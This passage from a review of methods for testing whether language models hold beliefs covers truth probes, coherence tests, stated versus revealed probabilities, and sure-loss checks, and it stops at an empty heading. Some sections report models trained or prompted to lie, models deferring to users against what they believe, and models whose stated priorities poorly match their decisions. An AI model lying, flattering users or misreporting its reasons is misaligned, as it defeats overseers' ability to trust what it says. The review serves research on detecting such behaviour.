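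Unlike accuracy, coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. In 2022 Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without any labels. For each statement and its negation, the probe gives probabilities p₁ and p₂, and training minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

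The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero.

Any property that holds of exactly one sentence in each pair gets a perfect score. "Most Westerners believe this" would score about as well as "this is true", and so would "this is true in the world of a certain novel". The method's results also failed to hold up when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations, and they blame this fragility on the range of properties that can score well.

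Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues later tested milder changes in wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), they added typos to true and false statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. On simple facts in their original wording, probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores fell steadily as the sentences became less like ordinary text. The team trained new probes on the altered sentences, so the old probes' failure to transfer can't explain the decline. But a small model may not understand a badly garbled sentence, so some of the decline may reflect poor comprehension rather than a failure of belief.

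Perfect coherence would be too strict a requirement for people, let alone models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' credences are seldom exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments would usually make them so. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models pass consistency checks more often. Both results come from models' answers, and a probe's outputs could be incoherent even when the answers are coherent.

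### Uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a representation of truth should work the same way across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know, but the most useful beliefs to read concern statements nobody has checked, so the probe must generalise. A probe trained on cities would give wrong answers about numbers if "true" were at the opposite end of the same line in activation space. Uniformity alone is weak evidence that a representation tracks truth, since a detector for the word "not" also works the same way on every subject.

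Marks and Tegmark provided early evidence both for and against uniformity. In Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", but in Llama-2-70B the two were aligned. At one layer of the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles. Herrmann and Levinstein counted these differences as weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark thought that larger models develop a more general representation of truth.

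Some of their evidence for generality has held up. Probes trained on number comparisons were right about the meanings of Spanish words 97% of the time in both models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain this, and a classifier given only the words was right 49% of the time.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the failure with negation came from the probes or the models. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 even on ordinary statements, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. They concluded that weaker models represent truth inconsistently and that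 simple probes are good enough. However, they counted any score above 0.5, the chance level, as success.

They also tested each model at a single layer, and the choice of layer matters greatly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Both papers measured the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false item scores above every true one.

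| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Statements about cities, layers 4 to 10 | Their negations | About 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step arithmetic, layer 25 | Simple, negated and paired statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting cities in a list of two | Counting cities in a list of five | 0.57 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |
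| Ying and colleagues | The five kinds of truth | Answers changed to agree with a user | About 0.55 |

Despite the apparent complete failure in the first row, the same kind of probe generalised well to negations in the middle layers. In early layers, the activations mostly reflect whether words go together, and do not yet reflect how "not" reverses a sentence's truth value. The failures with counting and longer sums are harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer these questions itself, and a model that can't do a sum may have no belief about the result. But a probe trained on the lists of five scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained some information about the right answer that the other probe missed.

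The truth direction also depends on the prompt's wording. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained on activations from such prompts sometimes generalised better, perhaps because the question leads the model to assess the statement instead of just processing it.

The last row of the table comes from cases where a model may be saying something it doesn't believe. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. That label is questionable, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics might have changed its belief. If so, a probe for belief should not flag the new answer as a lie.

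They also trained a single probe on all these domains together, and it did well on every one. A general truth direction therefore exists in the activations, even though probes trained on one domain often miss it. Knowing this is less helpful for a new domain, since nobody can train on every domain in advance.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested did poorly, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney trained 13 models to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Probes had detected lies better in more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but their performance dropped sharply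 on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

### Use

The last criterion is that the model should use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. This is close to Harding's criterion of use, and Herrmann and Levinstein also recommend testing it by intervention. Suppose a researcher finds the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shifts it towards falsity. If someone then asks the model what to take out in the rain, it should be less likely to recommend an umbrella.

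Marks and Tegmark did a simpler version. They gave Llama-2-13B the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations in three groups shifted the answer towards "TRUE". The first group was at the city's name and probably encoded the city. The second was at the end of the prompt and encoded the word the model was about to output. The third was at the end of the statement, where Marks and Tegmark think the model stores whether the statement is true.

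Use is not enough by itself to make an internal state a belief. The activations at the end of the prompt, for example, affect the answer only because they already encode the word "TRUE" or "FALSE". A test like the umbrella test is better because it doesn't include a question about truth.

The right effect is also harder to predict for beliefs than for grammatical number, because the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, though the two will say different things.

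Ying and colleagues found that a model may not use its most general representation of truth. They shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along various truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Shifts along domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, whereas shifts along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. But the questions were all factual, and the general direction also reflected deference to users, so it may have been the wrong direction for this test.

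### What models believe about their own sentience

In a study first posted in January 2026, Kaiser and Enderby applied all four criteria to a question whose answer nobody can check. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* examines whether models believe they are sentient, meaning roughly that they are conscious and have good or bad feelings. Kaiser and Enderby asked models from three families 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and asked the same questions about humans and language models in general. They then used three kinds of probe to check whether the models believed their own answers.

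They trained the probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To separate beliefs from outputs, they repeated these questions while instructing the model to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No". They also included questions that training had probably taught models to answer with false denials, such as whether they have information about making weapons.

Qwen3-32b gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself. The most reliable probe, a logistic regression, gave 0.98 and 0.07. The paper finds no clear evidence that the model's denials are untruthful.

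They judge that their approach seems to satisfy accuracy and use, partly satisfies coherence and has some support on uniformity. The evidence for accuracy is good, since the logistic regression did well on questions held out from training. Coherence is only partial because the other two probes sometimes gave low probabilities to both a claim and its negation. For uniformity, they retrained the logistic regression on facts about animals, cities and general knowledge, and its average for the model's own sentience only fell from 0.07 to 0.06. This is encouraging, but agreement between two probes doesn't show that either generalises to sentience.

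The claim that the model uses what the probe reads is the weakest. When told always to answer "Yes", the model changed its answers, but the logistic regression probe's results stayed fairly stable. This shows that the probe does not merely predict the output, but an intervention on the activations would be needed to show that the model uses the information.

### Whether language models ought to be coherent

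Language models learn from text, which contains many contradictions, unlike the world that people learn from. Hofweber and colleagues therefore ask why anyone should expect a model's beliefs to be coherent. If half of the training texts about a battle place it in spring and half in autumn, a model that gives both dates a high probability may have learned its data well.

They accept this objection for models with only pretraining. In their view, such models have no beliefs, because their internal states are correct if they help to predict text, whether or not they are true. Even a false internal model of the world would count as correct if it made the text easier to predict. Like Williams, they think feedback on truthfulness can make truth part of the standard. Two contradictory beliefs could not both meet that standard, since they cannot both be true.

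A similar argument applies to credences. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim by asking whether it is true and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where "yes" and "no" include other ways of agreeing and disagreeing. If a model gives 60% to agreeing, 20% to disagreeing and 20% to avoiding the question, its credence is 0.75. They acknowledge that this would not work for a model that lies.

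Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in P and 0.5 in not-P. One can measure its inaccuracy by adding the squared differences between its credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false).

| Credences in P and not-P | Inaccuracy if P is true | Inaccuracy if P is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, even if it learned from contradictory text.

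This reply assumes that fine-tuning rewards truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that it might instead reward what the human raters believe, a difficulty Williams's account also faces. They also concede that incoherence in a fine-tuned model is hard to interpret, since the model may have failed to be rational or may have correctly learned incoherent text. In related work, they trained models on text with a controlled amount of incoherence and found that the incoherence of the models' probabilities varied with it. They take this to suggest that norms of rationality affect models, but a model that simply learned its data would show the same pattern.

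A norm of coherence could affect a model only if something inside the model responded to incoherence. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports tentative evidence of such a response in a small version of Gemma 3. A probe separated coherent statements from contradictory or puzzling ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). The experiment used only 85 statements, and Lee did not test whether the model uses this information.

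Herrmann and Levinstein have a simpler defence, which does not depend on what models ought to do. They treat coherence as a condition for describing a state as a belief. If the states a probe reads are badly incoherent, calling them beliefs won't help anyone predict or understand the model, though the incoherence isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Like Millière and Buckner, they deny that a model's training objective fully describes what it does, and they compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but left them able to track the truth. Their defence is more useful to a tester, who can measure how coherent the states are without first deciding what the model is for.

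### Whether uniformity is about the model at all

A model could use one representation of truth for cities and another for arithmetic, and both could guide its answers well. Requiring uniformity across subjects therefore seems to help researchers rather than describe the model. Herrmann and Levinstein largely agree, and call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of truth. But if nobody could predict where to look for each new belief, they think it would not be useful to say that the model represents truth.

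They add that what counts as uniform depends on the available methods. For instance, probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers. If researchers found a rule that predicted the right layer for each kind of sentence, a probe that followed this rule could be uniform even though no probe at a single layer was. The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that such a rule is possible, since the truth of simple facts became readable in early to middle layers and the truth of arithmetic only in later ones.

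This reply has the awkward consequence that a better probe could turn a state into a belief without any change to the model. It seems better to treat uniformity as a condition on the evidence for a belief than as a condition on belief itself. A researcher who wants to read a model's beliefs about unsettled questions needs a probe that generalises, but a model can have beliefs that are hard to read. The steering results of Ying and colleagues also give a practical reason for this distinction. Requiring uniformity for belief would mean choosing the general direction, even though the domain-specific directions were more likely to be what the model used.

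## Testing attributed beliefs against decisions

Probes need access to a model's activations, which the companies behind most commercial models do not share. In 2026 several teams developed tests that need only a model's answers. Some compare the probabilities a model gives in its answers with the decisions it makes, and others check whether its answers are consistent with one another. A belief should help explain what its holder does, so these tests can show whether those probabilities are beliefs in more than a figurative sense.

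### Two conditions on a stated belief

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probability a model states when asked, called its elicited belief, could be the belief behind its decisions. In the experiments, a model read a patient's details and stated the probability that the patient had a certain disease. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and chose a diagnosis. This kept the model from simply matching its decision to a probability it had already stated.

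Decisions also depend on desires, which is the problem Ramsey solved for people. Yamin and colleagues get around it by assuming very little about what a model wants. They ask whether it acts like a *perturbed utility maximiser*, an agent that tends to choose better options but does not always choose the best one. Such an agent picks the choice probabilities q that maximise

Σₐ qₐUₐ − C(q),

where Uₐ is the expected utility of action a under the agent's credences. C is a strictly convex function of the choice probabilities, which lets the agent vary its choices instead of always taking the best option. One common C makes qₐ proportional to exp(Uₐ). Suppose that treating an ill patient has a utility of 2, treating a healthy one has a utility of −1, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. At a credence of 50%, treatment has an expected utility of 0.5, and the agent treats 62% of such patients.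 At a credence of 80%, the expected utility is 1.4, and it treats 80% of them. Other versions of C describe agents that guard against the worst case or that stay close to a default policy.

Two conditions hold for every agent of this kind, whatever its utilities. The first is that, given the agent's belief, its action carries no further information about the outcome:

P(action | belief, outcome) = P(action | belief).

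Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 50% chance of being ill. It treats 50 of them, and 35 of these turn out to be ill, compared with 15 of the 50 it leaves untreated. The stated probability is accurate, since 50 of the 100 are ill. But if the model believed 50% for every patient, treatment would have the same expected utility for all 100. The model could then choose whom to treat only by something like a coin toss, and about 25 of the 50 treated patients would be ill. Its actual choices separate ill patients from healthy ones better than chance, so in some sense the model has information about who is ill that its stated probability does not reflect.

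Inaccurate beliefs can pass this test. If 80 of the 100 patients were ill, including 40 of those treated and 40 of those untreated, the model's 50% estimate would be badly wrong, but knowing which patients it treated would not help predict who was ill. Some agents that do not maximise expected utility also pass, such as people who weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The second condition is that choices move in a consistent direction as the belief rises. With only two actions, the probability of treating must never fall as the stated probability of illness rises, or else never rise. The test allows both directions because it assumes nothing about what the model wants. With more actions, let dₐ be how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. There must be some set of values dₐ, not all equal, for which

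Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ whenever p < p′.

Suppose a model can rule out the disease (d = 0), defer the decision (d = 0.5) or diagnose the disease (d = 1).

| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The share of deferrals rises and then falls, but the sum keeps rising, so the model passes.

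Yamin and colleagues prove that, when C only has to be convex rather than strictly convex, both conditions hold if and only if some perturbed utility maximiser that really has the stated beliefs would produce exactly the same pattern of beliefs, actions and outcomes. If both conditions hold, no other test of these data could rule out the stated beliefs without further assumptions about the model's utilities.

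### What the medical tests found

The team tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. This gave 16 model-dataset pairs, with 200 cases in each dataset.

The first condition failed in all 16 pairs, but often not by much. To measure how much, the team predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's action together. In the example above, adding the action would change the estimates from 50% for everyone to 70% for treated patients and 30% for untreated ones. The average squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, a drop of 16%. The actual drop averaged about 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Among the models, it averaged 15% for Llama-4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5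 with high reasoning. The drop was clearly greater than zero in only 8 of the 16 pairs.

The results for the second condition were better. Choices moved strictly in one direction in 9 pairs. Another 6 pairs met a weaker version of the condition, which allows choices to stay the same. Only one pair, Llama-4 Scout on the fever cases, violated even the weaker version. The weaker version is easy to satisfy, since a model that deferred on every patient would meet both conditions in the theorem, whatever probabilities it stated. Strict movement is therefore much better evidence that the stated belief guides decisions.

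A model can fail the first condition without holding back a belief. Suppose a model follows a guideline to treat everyone over 70, and older patients are ill more often. Its actions then carry information about illness even if its stated probabilities are honest. Yamin and colleagues rule out this explanation by assuming that the agent's utilities can depend only on the action and the patient's true condition, not on other details such as age. This assumption is reasonable, because if utilities could depend on every detail, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the model assigns high utility to that action in that case. But their test therefore counts a rule of thumb that happens to track illness as part of what the model believes.

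### One latent belief behind many answers

A single stated probability might also misreport a sound belief, just as people often struggle to put a number on how sure they are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, therefore treats each answer as a noisy measurement of a latent belief z, a number between 0 and 1 that is inferred from many answers and used to predict the others.

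Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. They answered 16 prompts for each case. In three, they estimated how likely the event was, as a number, as a range and in words. In the other 13, they made decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

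For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume

logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)). This makes "yes" more likely as z rises. The point at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely is where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, the model switches at a latent belief of about 38%. The stated probability follows a Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ) distribution, which has an average of z, and φ sets how closely the answers cluster around it. Once z is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of each other, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

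These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it were complicated enough. Newman's proof relies on a similar freedom. If the rule for each prompt must be simple, the attempt to decode the behaviour from one number can fail.

It largely succeeded for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly, where chance is 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. Allowing two latent numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

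Some agreement between answers would be expected even without a belief, because all 16 prompts about a patient contain the same details. It is more impressive that one number was enough to account for the answers, and that Smolin and Wilder could fit the rules on two domains and then predict decisions in the third with good accuracy for the strongest models. The prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, so a model could have written down a probability and compared it with the instructions. That would explain the consistency, but a probability would still be guiding the decision.

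For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking these models for a probability is therefore a reasonable way to measure their latent beliefs, but it is much less reliable for weaker models.

### Bets, thresholds and framing

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came in matched sets, which test whether a model acts on its belief in the way the instructions require. One version offers a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not. With a credence of p, the expected gain is

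p × r − (1 − p) × 1,

which is positive when p > 1/(r + 1). A model that gives an event a 60% chance should therefore accept a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and anyone who only wants more points should take it at any credence above one third.

A second version tells the model to act if the probability is at least 33.3%. A third tells it that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. An agent that minimises expected loss would make the same decision under all three prompts. The experiment set this ratio, r, to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

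In weaker models, the decision threshold depended on the wording. Accepting a bet often required a higher latent belief than taking the same action under another description. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots.

The weaker models could still have beliefs despite the framing effects. Someone who turns down the bet at 60% might just dislike risk. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have a degree of belief but convert it into numbers and actions inconsistently. Their evidence is that each kind of decision still changed systematically with z, even though the switching points did not match. This is plausible, but a belief that leads to different decisions whenever the wording changes is less useful for predicting what a model will do.

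### Beliefs that change with the reasoning

Another experiment tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same model can therefore hold different beliefs about the same case in different conversations. Probabilities also predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning.

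This suggests another explanation for some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Suppose a model concludes in one conversation that a patient has a 40% chance of being ill, and in another concludes 60% and treats the patient. It could be reporting and acting honestly in both, but the decision to treat would carry information that the stated 40% lacks. In line with this, when Smolin and Wilder replaced the single stated probability with a latent belief inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the outcome. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

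*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents' actions fit their decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though the beliefs became less certain.

### Reading a belief off a switch point

If the tester sets the penalties for errors, the model's decisions can reveal a probability to compare with its stated one. Suppose the tester raises the break-even probability from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, and the model labels a case positive up to 60% and negative from 70% on. Its decisions then reveal a belief between 60% and 70%. If its stated probability is 30%, it is not acting on that number.

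Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using artificial data with known probabilities. Each model was given a set of past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features, and had to judge a new one. The method works only if the decisions switch once. If a model's decision is "positive" at 30%, "negative" at 40% and "positive" again at 50%, its decisions don't reveal any single belief. The table shows how often the decisions had a consistent order.

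| Model and reasoning setting | No features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71% | 45% |

In the first three rows, stated and revealed beliefs were also close. They differed more for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. The real difference is probably larger, because the comparison leaves out every case where decisions switched back and forth.

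Sun and colleagues also distinguish the loss due to bad beliefs from the loss due to acting against them. Suppose the true probability is 30%, the model's stated probability is 50%, and the loss is 4 for a false positive and 6 for a missed case. Given the true probability, the expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for a positive label and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for a negative one. The stated 50% favours the positive label, so acting on it would add an avoidable loss of 1.0. If the model instead outputs the negative label, there is no avoidable loss. The analysis records a belief loss of 1.0 and an "optimisation residual" of −1.0. A negative residual means that the decision was better than the one the stated belief favoured, as it was for the patients above.

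To find out whether mismatches came from poor decision-making, the team gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action for that probability, so its earlier mismatches more likely came from acting on something other than its stated belief. Without reasoning, it chose the best action in only 87% to 90% of cases, so some of its errors probably came from failing to work out the best decision.

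Training can make a model's decisions less consistent with its stated beliefs. When Sun and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B only for good decisions about hail warnings, its decisions agreed with its stated beliefs less often than before. Its total loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.184, but the part due to inaccurate stated beliefs fell by only 0.020. When they rewarded only accurate beliefs, the belief loss fell by 0.125 but the total loss fell by only 0.024. A developer who trains a model to act well therefore cannot assume that its stated probabilities will explain its actions.

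### Inferring what the model wants

When nobody specifies how much worse one error is than the other, we can use the same calculation to infer the ratio from the model's decisions and stated probabilities. A model that treats patients whenever it states a probability of illness of at least 20% acts as if missing an illness were four times as bad as treating a healthy person, since 1/(4 + 1) = 20%. This inference assumes that the stated probability matches the model's credence. If the model's credence is really 40% when it states 20%, the ratio is 1.5 instead of 4.

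*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated these costs from the stated beliefs and decisions of the same four models on the same medical tasks. The team also asked each model what costs it would use. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the estimated costs matched 82% of its decisions, but the costs it reported matched only 24%, which is a poor result for a model's account of its own priorities. With high reasoning, the figures were 75% and 58%. Part of the gap is expected because the team fitted the estimated costs to the decisions. In some settings the models also deferred on almost every patient, which is easy to predict with a very low cost of deferring.

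When Yamin and colleagues put the models' own earlier probability estimates in the prompt, this changed the estimated costs as well as the belief. The models deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly. The decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning then matched the estimated costs in every case. Reminding a model of its stated belief can thus make it act more consistently, but its behavior is then weaker evidence of how it acts without the reminder.

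### Sure losses

The remaining tests come from representation theorems. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible option, which nobody can collect. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three related theorems for a finite set of answers. Each gives a condition that the answers meet if and only if some set of credences, some utility function or both could explain them.

The simplest test comes from Bruno de Finetti, who showed that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can use them to build a set of bets that is certain to profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to forecasts of daily share returns. One model gave a 40.00% chance that a return would fall in a certain range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next range up, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two should add up to the third,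 but they add up to 78.33%.

Suppose the model buys and sells $1 bets at these prices. A trader sells it the bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents and buys the two separate bets from it for 78.33 cents. If the return falls in either range, the trader collects $1 and pays out $1. If it falls in neither, none of the bets pays out. Either way, the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.11 cents for each dollar staked.

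Andrews and Sarkar use the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked as their measure of incoherence:

max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. The result can also be understood without bets, as the smallest change one must allow in each stated probability to make them all coherent. In the example, raising the first two by 1.11 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.11 is just enough.

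They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a share and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when asked about two shares or several days together, or when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as a user's comment that their phone battery was at 70%. Asking about all 14 events for one share in a single prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. The model can therefore make its forecasts fit together within one prompt, but its answers in separate conversations do not seem to draw on one coherent set of forecasts.

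Sure-loss tests, like other coherence checks, work even when nobody knows the right answers, but they do not show whether a model acts on its probabilities. In Yamin and colleagues' medical experiments, the models whose beliefs best fitted their decisions were not necessarily the most coherent. One coherence check compared a patient's overall probability of illness with the weighted average across subgroups. If 40% of similar patients smoke, and a model gives 50% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, it should give 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% overall. The models' overall probabilities were typically much further from the weighted average than those of a simple statistical baseline.

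A set of probabilities can also be coherent but absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

### Choices that fit some utility function

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem concerns the preferences of someone who repeatedly divides a budget between goods as prices change. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bananas. When apples cost $1 and bananas $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 bananas. When apples cost $2 and bananas $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 bananas. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left. The first choice suggests that it prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the reverse, so no utility function that ranks more goods above fewer fits both choices.

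Afriat proved that choices fit some such function if and only if they contain no contradiction of this kind, including any that run through a chain of several choices. A standard measure of how close the choices come to fitting is the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied without leaving a contradiction. In the example it is 0.8, because the other basket always cost 80% of the budget.

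Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong tested GPT-3.5 in this way in 2023, on decisions about risk, time, other people's welfare and food. According to Andrews, its average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in similar experiments. But each choice involved only two goods and the number of budgets was limited, so there were fewer chances to find a contradiction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model and its version, and do not show that a language model has a stable utility function.

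### Choices that fit a single credence

Afriat's test cannot show whether a model has a credence in rain, because a utility function over baskets need not separate beliefs from desires. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition that does separate them for someone who buys claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as "it rains" or "it stays dry".

Suppose a model makes these two choices about tomorrow's weather:

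| Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 20 | 10 |
| $5 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 4 | 6 |

These choices pass Afriat's test. The first basket would have cost $15 at the second set of prices, which is more than $5, so choosing the second basket does not imply that the model prefers it to the first. But no single credence in rain fits both choices if extra money is never worth more to someone who already has more of it. In the first case, rain claims cost one and a half times as much as dry claims, so buying more of them makes sense only if the credence in rain is at least 60%. Buying more dry claims at equal prices, as in the second case, makes sense only if it is at most 50%.

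Echenique and Saito's condition detects this conflict from the prices. For each choice, take the price of the claim bought in greater quantity and divide it by the price of the other. Then multiply the results:

(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.5.

For choices that balance the states in this way, the product must not exceed 1. The full condition applies the same idea to longer sequences of choices. Choices satisfy it if and only if one set of credences and one utility function of the assumed kind explain them all.

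This is the most direct behavioural test of whether a model combines beliefs and desires as expected utility theory requires, but Andrews found no study that had run it on a language model. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Someone might want extra money more when it rains, perhaps because their roof leaks, and Andrews points out that a more general version of the condition allows for this. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most people fail too, because their choices fit some utility function but not expected utility with a single set of credences.

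### Choosing a test

The choice of test depends on what the tester needs to know and whether they can set the costs or learn the outcomes.

| Question | Test | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Could the stated probability be the belief behind the decisions? | The two conditions of Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout |
| Does one degree of belief predict many kinds of answer? | The latent belief of Smolin and Wilder | Nine models, including Gemma 3 4B, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Terra |
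| Do bad decisions come from bad stated beliefs? | The switch points and loss analysis of Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others |
| Do the stated probabilities fit together? | De Finetti's sure-loss test | 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Do choices fit a stable set of preferences? | Afriat's test | GPT-3.5 and some later models |
| Do choices fit one set of credences and one utility function? | Echenique and Saito's test | None known to Andrews |

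Only the first and third tests require the true outcomes or the right probabilities. A tester would have to rely on the others for a claim about an unsettled question, such as whether a patient will fall ill in ten years.

### What a model can pass without believing

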